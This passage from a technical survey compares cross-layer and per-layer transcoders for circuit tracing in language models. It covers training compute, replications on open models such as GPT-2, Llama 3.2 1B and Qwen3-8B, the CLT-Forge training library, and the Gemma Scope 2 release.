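A model might have good reason to use many steps where a CLT needs one. In many models, including the 18-layer one, the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Normalisation then shrinks everything in proportion, so information from an early layer fades unless later layers keep amplifying it. A reader probably loses little when a CLT combines those amplifying steps into one feature.

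But some steps that a CLT skips may matter. In the PLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other through later layers. The CLT graph shows none of this, even though the original model may work that way. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, uses a toy model to argue that CLT training encourages this kind of shortcut.

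Neither CLTs nor PLTs were clearly more faithful in the test of how changes spread through the model. They predicted the direction of an effect about equally well. The PLTs had a smaller squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest set their errors then accumulated slightly faster than the CLT's.

### Comparison at equal training cost

The examples above compare dictionaries with equal numbers of features, which favours the CLT. A 17-layer CLT takes five times as much compute as the PLTs on the same number of tokens.

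For the same compute and the same number of training tokens, the PLTs could therefore have five times as many features as the CLT. But if the tokens grow in proportion to the features, as they roughly do in Anthropic's runs, compute grows with the square of the dictionary size, and the PLTs could have only about 2.2 times as many features (the square root of five). Training a CLT with 10 million features would then take as much compute as training PLTs with about 22 million.

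Ameisen and colleagues conclude from their results at equal compute that CLTs need no more compute than PLTs to reach a given level of circuit understanding, and probably less. They argue that a CLT needs far fewer features in total to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature takes.

The graph scores support this. If switching to a CLT improved the scores more than enlarging the dictionary did, then using the same compute to train a PLT with a few times as many features would probably have helped less. Path length also supports it, because extra features can make a PLT more accurate but can't let it skip layers. A chain of amplifying features would therefore remain a chain however large the dictionary was.

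The argument is weaker for someone who doesn't care about short paths or doubts that they are faithful. On the "telephone" prompt, the CLT's completeness was only 0.02 higher than the PLTs', and the CLT took about five times the training compute if both used the same number of tokens. PLTs trained with as much compute might well have matched or beaten the CLT.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to deeper models, because the comparison used a 17-layer CLT. By the parameter formula, a CLT has 5 times as many parameters as PLTs with the same number of features at 17 layers, 11 times as many at 42 layers and 26 times as many at 100. To remain worthwhile, a CLT for a deep model would have to reduce the number of features by a correspondingly larger factor. It might, because a deeper model has more layers in which PLTs would need to repeat a feature.

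Better engineering could make CLTs the better choice. The equal-compute comparison used dense training, and sparse kernels would save more on a CLT than on PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest a design that needs less compute, in which all features share one learned linear transformation between each pair of layers instead of each feature having a separate decoder vector for every later layer. In a large dictionary, these shared transformations would add few parameters, so a 17-layer CLT would need little more compute than PLTs of the same size. They had not tested whether this design would work as well.

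They don't insist on CLTs, either. They expect that a group that finds PLTs easier to build could get interesting results with them too.

### Use on Claude models

Lindsey and colleagues made Anthropic's main published use of the Haiku CLTs in a paper released on the same day as the methods paper. They studied nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including arithmetic, medical diagnosis and planning rhymes in poems. All nine studies could use CLTs that Anthropic had already trained, so the training compute was spread over all of them.

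No compute figure seems to be public for a CLT on any newer Claude model, and the formula can't be used to calculate one because Anthropic keeps the depth and width of its Claude models private. The Haiku runs are also a poor basis for guessing, because even with 30 million features they left about a fifth of the MLP outputs unexplained, and a more capable model may need a much larger dictionary to do as well.

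## Replications on small open models: whether cheaper designs do as well

Anthropic compared CLTs with PLTs on a model that outsiders can't inspect. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues made similar comparisons on open models. They came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire, the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and Decode, which runs Neuronpedia. According to Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), four teams divided the work and tested eleven types of transcoder. Several of the designs were meant to provide the benefits of a CLT with less compute or memory.

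### CLTs and PLTs with equal numbers of parameters

Most of the tests used GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers and a width of 768. The researchers trained each transcoder on 100 million tokens and chose the dictionary sizes to give all designs roughly the same number of parameters. They published only the features per layer and the training tokens, and the other figures here follow from those.

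| | PLTs | CLT | Weight-tied CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per layer | 131,072 | 32,768 | 98,304 |
| Features in total | 1.57 million | 0.39 million | 1.18 million |
| Parameters | 2.4 billion | 2.3 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Training tokens per feature | 64 | 254 | 85 |

The PLTs and the CLT had similar parameter counts and trained on the same number of tokens, so they used about the same compute. Lindsey and colleagues give no training times, but by the formula, each run would take less than one H100-hour at half of peak speed.

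To compare the designs, the researchers built attribution graphs for 260 prompts. They plotted the average replacement score against L0 because a transcoder usually scores higher when more of its features are active.

CLTs generally scored higher than PLTs at up to a few hundred active features per token, the range that matters most for readable graphs. The same was true on Llama 3.2 1B, a newer Meta model with about a billion parameters. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that CLTs are worth using even when PLTs get equal compute, but Lindsey and colleagues also describe the PLTs as "not dramatically worse".

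The PLTs may have been at a disadvantage, since they had four times as many features as the CLT but trained on the same number of tokens. They got 64 tokens per feature, while Anthropic used 300 to 600. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but the PLTs would then have taken more compute to train than the CLT.

The researchers also tested how sparse a transcoder should be before pruning. They estimate that the training L0 should be about 5 to 10 times the number of features per token wanted in the final graph, so a graph with 20 features per token would need a training L0 of 100 to 200.

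### Skip connections

A cheap way to improve a PLT is to add a linear map from the MLP's input straight to its predicted output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}$$

The new matrix has $d^2$ entries. In GPT-2 that is about 590,000 parameters per layer, or 0.3% of the PLT.

In principle, skip connections could give a PLT some of a CLT's abilities. A feature adds its output to the residual stream, and the skip connections in later layers carry it into those layers' outputs, as if the feature had decoder vectors there.

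On GPT-2, skip connections lowered the reconstruction error at a given L0 but didn't improve the replacement score, and in most cases made it worse. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because a skip connection also passes on the errors of earlier layers. Anything the connection predicts correctly lowers the reconstruction loss, but only what comes from features counts toward the replacement score.

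On Llama 3.2 1B, skip PLTs had a net advantage over ordinary PLTs, though a smaller one than CLTs had. Because they add almost no training compute, they are worth trying on a new model. The GPT-2 result also shows that reconstruction error is an unreliable way to choose between designs for circuit tracing.

### Shared decoders

Most of a CLT's parameters are in its decoders, so another way to reduce its size is to share them. An incremental, or weight-tied, CLT has only one decoder matrix for each output layer, and the features of all earlier layers use it:

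$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{\ell} \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} a^{\ell'}$$

Each feature has an encoder in every layer, and its activation at layer 10 is the sum of the outputs of its encoders in layers 1 to 10. A 12-layer model then needs 12 decoder matrices instead of 78, and a 26-layer model needs 26 instead of 351. Because the activations can be kept as a running sum, training takes the same number of FLOPs as training PLTs with the same total number of features. Training still needs more memory for activations, because it can't finish the backward pass for one layer and discard that layer's activations before starting the next.

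These CLTs scored about the same as PLTs with the same number of parameters. Adding a skip connection raised their scores to about the level of ordinary CLTs. This is odd, since skip connections mostly hurt the other designs on GPT-2, and Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating why.

Even if that result holds up, weight tying reduced training compute on GPT-2 by only about 20%. The weight-tied CLT needed three times as many features as the ordinary CLT to match it, which offset most of the saving per feature. The saving could be much larger on deeper models, where an ordinary CLT has many more decoders per feature, but the researchers don't report testing this.

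They also tried giving each feature one decoder vector for all the layers it writes to. This reduces the number of parameters but not the FLOPs. The shared vector worked well only after they added a learned scale and offset for each output layer, and even then it didn't beat the incremental design.

### TopK and the cost of tuning

The TopK activation function keeps only the *k* most active features, which avoids the repeated runs needed to tune JumpReLU's sparsity penalty. If a JumpReLU CLT takes three full runs to tune and a TopK CLT takes one, TopK cuts total training compute by two thirds. TopK alone doesn't much reduce the compute for a single training run, although a fixed number of active features makes sparse decoding easier.

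On GPT-2, JumpReLU gave the best CLTs but needed more tuning. Its sparsity penalty interacts with the learning rate and the scale of the tanh function, and poor settings can leave many dead features, which never activate. TopK can also produce dead features, but an extra loss term can reduce their number. For PLTs, TopK and JumpReLU did about equally well, and on Llama 3.2 1B there was little difference between them.

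Zhuo and colleagues made a more detailed comparison on Qwen3-8B, using CLTs with 1.2 million features and averaging the graph scores over 100 prompts.

| | L0 | Variance unexplained | Dead features | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| TopK across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 |
| BatchTopK across all layers | 289 | 29.0% | not given | 0.578 |

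The two TopK designs with an L0 of 360 give the cleanest comparison. Choosing the 360 most active features from the whole model, instead of 10 from each layer, raised the replacement score by 0.04. This let the CLT use more features in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, and fewer in the last layers.

The JumpReLU result is harder to interpret. This CLT was probably not well tuned, since 41% of its features were dead, and Zhuo and colleagues used a different sparsity penalty from Anthropic's. So the table doesn't show that TopK beats JumpReLU at its best, though it does show how much quality a group could lose if it can do only a few tuning runs.

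BatchTopK sets the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, so difficult tokens can have more of them. After training, researchers have to replace this rule with a fixed threshold for each feature, because a token's features shouldn't depend on which other tokens are in the batch. In Zhuo and colleagues' test, this step raised the unexplained variance from 27.0% to 29.0%. *decode clt*, an open-source training library, nevertheless recommends training with BatchTopK and then converting to JumpReLU, in which case quality is best measured after the conversion.

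### End-to-end finetuning

The usual training loss penalises a transcoder's errors in matching each MLP's output, whether or not those errors affect the model's predictions. End-to-end training instead runs the model with its MLPs replaced and penalises changes in the final output. This takes more compute because every training step runs forwards and backwards through the whole language model.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) proposes a way to train SAEs with less compute than full end-to-end training. It adds a short finetuning stage at the end of ordinary training that combines the reconstruction loss with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the altered model's output probabilities are from the original's. The resulting SAEs did about as well on next-token prediction as fully end-to-end ones, but results on interpretability benchmarks were mixed.

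Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to a skip PLT for GPT-2. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the unexplained variance stayed at about 23%, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. The finetuned transcoder was better at imitating the model's output but slightly worse for drawing graphs, so they didn't take the method further. They ran only one experiment, with one weighting of the two losses, and suggest that more weight on reconstruction might have worked better.

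### Training with few GPUs

For a small group, memory is often a bigger obstacle than FLOPs. The earlier estimate of 16 bytes per parameter included a 32-bit copy of every weight. Lindsey and colleagues found they could keep the weights in 16-bit precision if they used stochastic rounding, which rounds each number up or down at random so that small updates aren't always lost. Without the copy, training needs 12 bytes per parameter. They also had some success with a version of Adam without momentum, which keeps one running average per parameter instead of two and reduces the total to 8 bytes.

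For a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, these changes would reduce the memory from 1.1 TB to 0.8 TB and then to about 0.53 TB. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, so training would then fit on a single server, with some room for activations. This matters because connections between servers are usually much slower than those within one, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that a slow connection can severely reduce training speed. However, they were still evaluating training without momentum.

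Storage is easier to reduce. Like the ByteDance group, Lindsey and colleagues recommend a refillable buffer of shuffled activations, since storing the full set for Llama 3.2 1B takes more than 130 TB per billion tokens. They also found that skipping the shuffling made training less stable but hardly affected the final quality.

EleutherAI's library clt-training computes the language model's activations as it needs them, without storing or shuffling them. Each GPU runs the language model on different text, and the GPUs then share the resulting MLP inputs so they all work on the same tokens. Each GPU computes feature activations for its own portion of the features. The GPUs exchange only the active features, apply TopK again to the combined set, and each reconstruct a different slice of the MLP outputs.

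This takes less communication than Anthropic's method of adding up full-size partial reconstructions from every GPU. EleutherAI compared the two methods on four A40s, an older and slower GPU with 48 GB of memory. With 524,288 features, 64 of them active, clt-training ran at 47.8% of the theoretical speed, compared with 40% for Anthropic's method. A faster TopK routine raised clt-training's figure to 53.8%. Replacing TopK with Groupmax, which keeps the most active feature in each of several groups, raised it to 65.3%.

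These figures suggest that modest hardware can train transcoders fairly efficiently. But the benchmark measured only the transcoder's forward and backward passes, so it doesn't show how long a complete training run takes.

### Whether the extra cost buys less faithful circuits

The case for CLTs in these tests rests on the replacement score, but a CLT could score high even if it skips steps the model actually performs.

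*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the 2026 conference version of the LessWrong post mentioned earlier, demonstrates this with a toy model. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer computes the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer computes their AND.

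A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, in which four features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. A graph drawn from this CLT would show one step where the network has two, but would have a perfect replacement score of 1 because there are no reconstruction errors. A PLT trained on the same network did learn the second step.

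The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. Anthropic's penalty depends on the combined length of all of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes to nine layers with vectors of length 1, the combined length is $\sqrt{9} = 3$, whereas nine separate features, one in each layer, would have a total length of 9. With TopK, extra decoder vectors add no penalty, since only the number of active features counts. Both methods therefore encourage a CLT to compute something once in an early layer and write it to all later layers, rather than reproduce each step.

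A lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for a complete one. The toy model shows that a CLT can take this shortcut, not how often it does so in practice. The researchers looked for signs of it in real models and found three:

- On GPT-2, the first layer of a CLT had over three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer.
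- On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the direct contributions to the output in CLT graphs came from features in the first two layers. In PLT graphs, all layers contributed about equally.
- On a passage from the MIT software licence where the next word is "sell", the CLT and PLT graphs gave different explanations. The CLT graph looked like pure memorisation. The PLT graph combined memorisation with general features for lists of present-tense verbs.

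The third result is the most persuasive, because the researchers tested the verb features in the model itself. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and the same intervention had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. They found no matching features in the CLT. But this is one prompt, and the CLT may have lacked those features for another reason, such as the size of its dictionary.

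The first two results are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a CLT is supposed to replace a chain of repeated features with one early feature, as it did with Copenhagen, and this also shifts activity towards the first layers. The pattern also doesn't seem to be universal. In Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs for Qwen3-8B, the number of active features peaked in layer 16 of 36, although some early layers had more active features than their low reconstruction error would suggest. In the joint study, Google DeepMind's team reports that activity in its transcoders generally increased through the model and dropped sharply only in the last few layers.

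PLTs are not a reliable standard for judging CLTs. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a single-layer transcoder learned to imitate a network that computes absolute values. When one input appeared repeatedly in the training data, the transcoder developed a special feature for it, although the network treated that input like any other. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found a related problem in real models. Only features that closely matched a single MLP neuron reliably responded to small changes in the input as the MLP did. The other features also varied more between training runs, so some of them may reflect the training process more than the model.

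A better test is to trace a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Earlier research had found neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens. By the formula, this training would take about 1.1 H100-hours.

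The CLT found relevant features, but they worked differently from the neurons. One promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. The features looked more like special cases than a general rule for comparing numbers. The CLT may have replaced the rule with special cases, or Goodfire may have missed the rule by choosing features from a single prompt.

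On present evidence, CLTs produce more complete graphs than PLTs for the same compute, but nobody has shown that those graphs are more faithful. Neither design was clearly better in Ameisen and colleagues' intervention tests, which are more relevant to faithfulness than the replacement score is. Researchers have good reason to train a CLT if they want a short, readable account of a prompt, but PLTs may be the better choice, and the easier one to train, if they need to know whether the model took an intermediate step.

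The simplest suggestion for making CLTs more faithful is to penalise the decoder vector for each layer separately, so that the penalty would no longer favour features that write to many layers. Hansen tried this on CLTs for Qwen3 models, but saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers and found the penalty harder to calibrate.

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to nearby layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts and also save compute. In an 80-layer model, a feature in an ordinary CLT has 40.5 decoder vectors on average. Limiting each feature to five layers would reduce that to about 4.9 and make the whole CLT about seven times smaller. The toy-model study did not test this, and Lindsey and colleagues list it as an open question.

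## CLT-Forge on Llama 3.2 1B: a measured training run

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library for training CLTs. They trained a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of the model's 16 layers, using 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The run took 17 hours on one server with eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours.

### Measured time and the formula

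The CLT has 1.05 million features. The model's width is 2,048, and each feature has 8.5 decoder vectors on average plus one encoder vector, which makes 20.4 billion parameters. By the formula used for Anthropic's Gemma estimates, training takes

$$6 \times 2.04 \times 10^{10} \times 3 \times 10^{8} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{19} \ \text{FLOPs}$$

or about 21 H100-hours at half of peak speed. The real run took 6.6 times as long, so the GPUs averaged about 7.6% of their 16-bit peak. These figures are arithmetic from the published dimensions. Draye and colleagues give neither a FLOP count nor a utilisation.

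Low utilisation doesn't seem unique to this library. Zhuo and colleagues trained on about 33,000 tokens per step. If their timing test used the same batch size, a dense step of 1.025 seconds on 128 GPUs equals 1.4 × 10^14 operations per second per GPU, or 14% of an H100's peak. Each H100 in the CLT-Forge run reached about half that rate.

A training run may therefore take several times as many hours as the formula predicts. At CLT-Forge's efficiency, Anthropic's figure of 210 H100-hours for Gemma 2 2B would rise to about 1,400, and the 3,844 for Gemma 2 9B to about 25,000. A team with better-tuned software could probably use fewer hours.

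The number format may explain part of the gap. The estimate assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but the library's example configuration, which is for GPT-2, uses 32-bit numbers. An H100 multiplies 32-bit numbers at half the 16-bit speed in a mode that drops some precision, and at about a fifteenth of the 16-bit speed in full precision. If the Llama run used the faster mode, the GPUs reached about 15% of that mode's peak speed. Full precision is unlikely, because eight H100s could then do only 3.3 × 10^19 operations in 17 hours, which is less than dense training needs.

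The GPUs probably spent much of the remaining time waiting for data or for each other. Draye and colleagues don't break down the 17 hours, but the amount of data involved suggests where the delays could be.

### Storing or recomputing the activations

For each token, the inputs and outputs of all 16 MLPs are 32 vectors of 2,048 numbers, which take up 131 KB at 16-bit precision. CLT-Forge can recompute these activations during training or read them from a cache on disk.

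Recomputing the activations takes few operations. One pass of Llama 3.2 1B over 300 million tokens takes about 7 × 10^17 FLOPs, or 2% of the training estimate. If all eight GPUs ran the model on all of the text, the total would still be only 16% of that estimate. Draye and colleagues nevertheless measured the highest throughput when they read activations from a cache. Generating the cache is slower, but it only has to be done once.

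Whether a cache saves time depends on how often training reuses it. Let *c* be the time to compute one token's activations during training, *r* the time to read them from the cache, and *g* the time to generate and write the cached copy. If training uses each token *n* times, the cache is faster when

$$g + n r < n c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{g}{c - r}$$

If writing a token takes 1.5 times the time needed to compute it, and reading it takes 0.25 times that compute time, the break-even point is 1.5 / (1 − 0.25) = 2 uses.

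Draye and colleagues plot the break-even point for different numbers of workers generating the cache in parallel. With more workers, the cache is ready sooner and the break-even point falls. But this compares elapsed time, and ten workers still use about as many GPU-hours as one, so the single-worker break-even point is the relevant one for a group that pays by the GPU-hour.

A run that goes through its text only once can't reach a break-even point of 2 by itself. But tuning JumpReLU's sparsity penalty usually takes several runs, which can all read the same cache.

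The size of the cache is harder to pin down. Draye and colleagues put it at about 20 TB, which compression reduced to about 4 TB. The expected size at 16-bit precision is

$$3 \times 10^{8} \ \text{tokens} \times 32 \ \text{vectors} \times 2{,}048 \times 2 \ \text{bytes} \approx 39 \ \text{TB}$$

This agrees with the 130 TB per billion tokens that Lindsey and colleagues give for the same model. Draye and colleagues don't explain their published figure of 20 TB, which would be right if each number took one byte, or if the cache held half the tokens and training went through it twice. They report compression of up to 3.6 times, which would shrink 39 TB to about 11 TB, so 4 TB may be too little for a similar run.

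To compress the data, the software first rounds each number to 8 bits (int8), using one scale factor per layer, which halves the size. It then applies zstd, a general-purpose lossless compressor. Users can choose LZ4 instead, which is faster but compresses less.

Reading the cache fast enough may be a bigger problem than storing it. The run processed about 4,900 tokens per second, which requires reading 640 MB of activations per second at 16-bit precision. All eight GPUs need the same activations, so if each reads them separately, the total is over 5 GB per second.

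Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, timed a single loader on an Apple M5 computer. It delivered 319,000 tokens per second from an 8-bit cache, but each token was one GPT-2 vector of 768 numbers. A token in the Llama run has 85 times as many numbers, so the same loader would deliver about 3,700 tokens per second, which is slower than the run itself. This makes slow loading a plausible cause of the gap, but a server can use many loaders at once, so the GPUs may not have been waiting for data.

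### What 8-bit storage does to the features

Rounding the stored activations to 8 bits gave a reconstruction error of 12.5%. Draye and colleagues don't define this measure. If it is the length of the error divided by the length of the activation vector, the squared error is only 1.6%, which is small next to the 20 to 30% of variance their CLTs leave unexplained. If 12.5% is already a squared error, it is much more serious.

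The CLT-Forge paper also doesn't compare CLTs trained with and without the rounding. Yeung ran that kind of comparison for SAEs, training one on uncompressed GPT-2 activations and others on compressed copies of the same data in the same order. He counted an original feature as recovered if its activations correlated above 0.9 with those of some feature in the new SAE.

| Change to the training run | Size of the error | Features recovered |
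|---|---|---|
| 16-bit storage | 0.02% | 61% |
| 8-bit storage, one scale per token | 2.7% | 47% |
| 4-bit storage, each channel standardised | 10% | 38% |
| 4-bit storage, one scale per token | 46% | 16% |
| New random seed, no compression | none | 23% |

SAE training is so sensitive that when Yeung changed one number in a million by the smallest possible step, only 70.5% of the features were recovered. It is therefore fairer to compare the low recovery rates in the table with the rate for a new random seed, a change researchers accept as harmless. By that standard, every format in the table is acceptable except 4-bit storage with one scale per token.

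These changes wouldn't have shown up in the reconstruction error. The SAEs trained on the acceptable formats all left about 13.6% of the variance unexplained, even though they had learned quite different features.

If CLT-Forge's 12.5% error is the same kind as in the table, its 8-bit cache probably changes the features less than changing the random seed would. The evidence is indirect, since Yeung tested SAEs on small training budgets. A CLT also learns to predict MLP outputs, so the rounding affects its targets as well as its inputs.

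An error of 12.5% is large for 8-bit storage, and a few extreme values may be responsible. A single scale factor must cover the largest number in a layer, which leaves few levels for the ordinary ones. Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens whose activation vectors were more than 20 times the average length, and almost all of these were the first token of a text. CLT-Forge's GPT-2 example uses passages of only 16 tokens, so one in every 16 tokens is a first token. Standardising each channel, meaning each of the *d* positions in a vector, might also reduce the error. In Yeung's tests, it made 4-bit storage workable without making the files larger before compression.

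### Splitting the transcoder over eight GPUs

Training on several GPUs usually uses data parallelism, in which every GPU holds a complete copy of the network and processes different tokens, and the GPUs then average their gradients. At 16 bytes per parameter, this CLT and its optimizer data take up 326 GB, but an H100 has 80 GB. With data parallelism, a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B could have at most about 16,000 features per layer, a quarter of the number in this run. The CLT in the GPT-2 example needs about 27 GB, so data parallelism would work there.

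For larger models, CLT-Forge uses feature sharding, Anthropic's method of splitting the features across GPUs and summing the partial predictions with an all-reduce. With eight GPUs, each holds 8,192 of the 65,536 features in every layer, or 41 GB of the 326 GB. All eight process the same batch of tokens. They don't need to exchange gradients, because each parameter is on only one GPU.

Draye and colleagues compared data parallelism with feature sharding as they increased the number of features. Feature sharding needed far less memory per GPU. It also had higher throughput, probably because the GPUs had less data to combine. With data parallelism, they would have to combine 20.4 billion gradients at every update, or 41 GB at 16-bit precision. With feature sharding, they combine predictions, which are 32,768 numbers per token. At the GPT-2 example's settings of 65,536 tokens per update on eight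 GPUs, the predictions come to 4.3 GB. The two methods would combine equal amounts of data at about 620,000 tokens per update.

Fully sharded data parallelism spreads the parameters over the GPUs but temporarily gathers them when a GPU needs them for a calculation. Draye and colleagues consider it poorly suited to CLTs and found that it also runs into memory limits at larger sizes.

A CLT requires *L* times as much network traffic as a PLT, so for Llama 3.2 1B, each GPU sends 64 KB per token instead of 4 KB. Ameisen and colleagues reserve a fixed fraction of each GPU's memory for parameters, so a larger CLT uses more GPUs, but the FLOPs per GPU stay the same.

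Over the whole run, each GPU would send about 34 TB of partial predictions at 16-bit precision. The links between H100s in one server can carry about 450 GB per second in each direction, so the transfers would take less than two minutes. Even at a tenth of that speed, they would take about 13 minutes of the 17 hours, so they account for little of the gap.

Connections between servers are slower. For a CLT on Gemma 2 9B with 5 billion parameters on each GPU and a connection of 50 GB per second, the arithmetic for each token would take about 60 microseconds at half of peak speed, and the all-reduce would take about 12. If sparse kernels made the arithmetic ten times faster, it would take 6 microseconds, and the network would become the bottleneck. Ameisen and colleagues expect sparse kernels to have this effect.

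They also propose avoiding it by exchanging active features, as EleutherAI's clt-training does. For 100 active features, the positions and values take less than 1 KB per token, compared with 64 KB for the full predictions.

### Decoding only the active features

Decoder vectors make up about 90% of this CLT's parameters, and for any given token nearly all of them belong to inactive features. A dense decoder still multiplies them all, mostly by zero. CLT-Forge also has a sparse routine that looks up only the active features' decoder vectors and adds them together.

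Draye and colleagues measured how many active features there can be before the sparse routine becomes slower than the dense one. They tested dictionaries of different sizes at a width of 2,048. These limits are approximate and appear to be counts per layer.

| Features per layer | Multiple of the width | Break-even number of active features | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 8 | 20 | 0.12% |
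| 32,768 | 16 | 50 | 0.15% |
| 65,536 | 32 | 100 | 0.15% |

The sparse routine is faster only when fewer than about one feature in 650 to 800 is active, although by FLOPs alone it should be faster whenever any feature is inactive.

The reason is memory speed. A dense multiplication reads a decoder vector from memory once and uses it for many tokens. The sparse routine rereads the vector for every token on which the feature is active, and performs only one multiplication and one addition with each number. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so the sparse routine leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused. By this estimate the break-even point should be at about 0.3% of features, and the measured values are less than half of that. Memory bandwidth also limited Shabalin and Piotrowski's sparse encoder, which was only about twice as fast in practice.

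In the Llama run, the number of active features fell below 100 within the first third of training and kept falling. CLT-Forge monitors this number and switches to the sparse routine once it is low enough. The switch saves more time with a larger dictionary, because adding features slows the dense routine but not the sparse one.

It isn't clear whether the 17-hour run used the sparse routine. Draye and colleagues describe the routine as part of their library, but elsewhere in the paper they write that their design rules out specialised kernels. If the run used it, the GPUs performed fewer operations than the formula gives, and their utilisation was below 7.6%.

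JumpReLU makes the saving harder to achieve during training. Training a decoder takes three multiplications of equal size, which compute the prediction, the gradient for the decoder vectors and the gradient for the feature activations. An inactive feature has an activation of zero, so it adds nothing to the prediction and its decoder vectors get no gradient. But training with JumpReLU can still require the gradient for the feature's activation.

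This is because JumpReLU's thresholds are learned during training. A feature switches on abruptly at its threshold, so moving the threshold slightly changes nothing for almost any input, and the ordinary gradient is zero. Training therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which treats the jump as a slope within a band around the threshold. A feature just below its threshold is inactive but still inside the band, so the software has to read its decoder vectors to calculate whether switching it on would have helped. In CLT-Forge's GPT-2 example, the thresholds start at 0.03 and the band is 1.0 wide, so many inactive features could fall inside it.

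If the software calculates the activation gradient for every feature and skips inactive features only in the other two decoder multiplications, the FLOPs for this CLT fall by a factor of about 2.5. Ameisen and colleagues' upper limit of *L*/2 would be a factor of 8 for a 16-layer model. They think ignoring the gradients of inactive features might do no harm, and that another activation function could avoid the problem, but they had tried neither. CLT-Forge's lookup covers only active features, and Draye and colleagues don't report whether this affects the quality of the CLT.

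TopK fits sparse decoding better because the features it leaves out get no gradient from the reconstruction loss. Its fixed L0 also let Zhuo and colleagues use sparse decoding without monitoring L0 or handling lists of varying length.

### Quality and labelling

For GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B together, Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs explain 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The attribution graphs have replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. Anthropic's "telephone" graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, but the scores depend heavily on the prompt, so the difference doesn't show that the new CLTs are better. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score, which made the results unstable and noisy.

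The Llama CLT had about 290 training tokens per feature, close to the 300 in Anthropic's largest 18-layer run. The GPT-2 example has about 5,600, so training its CLT takes almost half as many FLOPs as training the Llama CLT, although it has only a twelfth of the parameters. The GPT-2 CLT may reconstruct long prompts less well, because it is trained on 16-token passages and not on activations from deep inside a longer text.

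A trained CLT still has no labels for its features. CLT-Forge runs text through the model, 10 million tokens in the example, and saves the passages on which each feature is most active. For the Llama CLT, this would take well under a tenth of an H100-hour at half of peak speed. The library can then have a language model describe each feature, which could take far more compute. If each of the million features needed a 2,000-token prompt, a labelling model with 8 billion parameters would use about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOPs, nearly as many as the formula gives for training the CLT. Researchers can avoid most of this compute by labelling only the features that appear in the graphs they study.

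## Gemma Scope 2: transcoders for open models of up to 27 billion parameters

CLT-Forge's run covered a model with about a billion parameters. Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues announced in December 2025, is an open collection of sparse dictionaries for all five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. It includes CLTs for only the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The transcoders for the 4B, 12B and 27B models are PLTs.

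### What the release contains

McDougall and colleagues trained several versions of each transcoder, with different dictionary sizes and sparsity targets.

| | PLTs for every layer | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 models | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 270M, 1B |
| Features | 16,384 or 262,144 per layer | 262,144 or 524,288, probably in total |
| Target L0 | 10 or 100 per layer | 50 or 150, probably in total |
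| Skip connections | With and without | With and without |

The researchers don't state whether the CLT feature counts are per layer or for the whole model. Totals are much more likely, because they assembled their multi-layer dictionaries from the features of single-layer ones, and their widest PLTs have 262,144 features, too few to supply 524,288 for each layer. A total of 524,288 would give the largest CLT an average of about 20,000 features in each of the 1B model's 26 layers, while a per-layer count would make the CLT 26 times larger.

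The sparsity targets of the PLTs and CLTs are further apart than they look because the PLT targets are per layer. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, according to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), so its PLTs have a total L0 of about 620 with 10 active features per layer and about 6,200 with 100. Even the sparser PLTs therefore produce far more graph nodes than a CLT with an L0 of 50 or 150.

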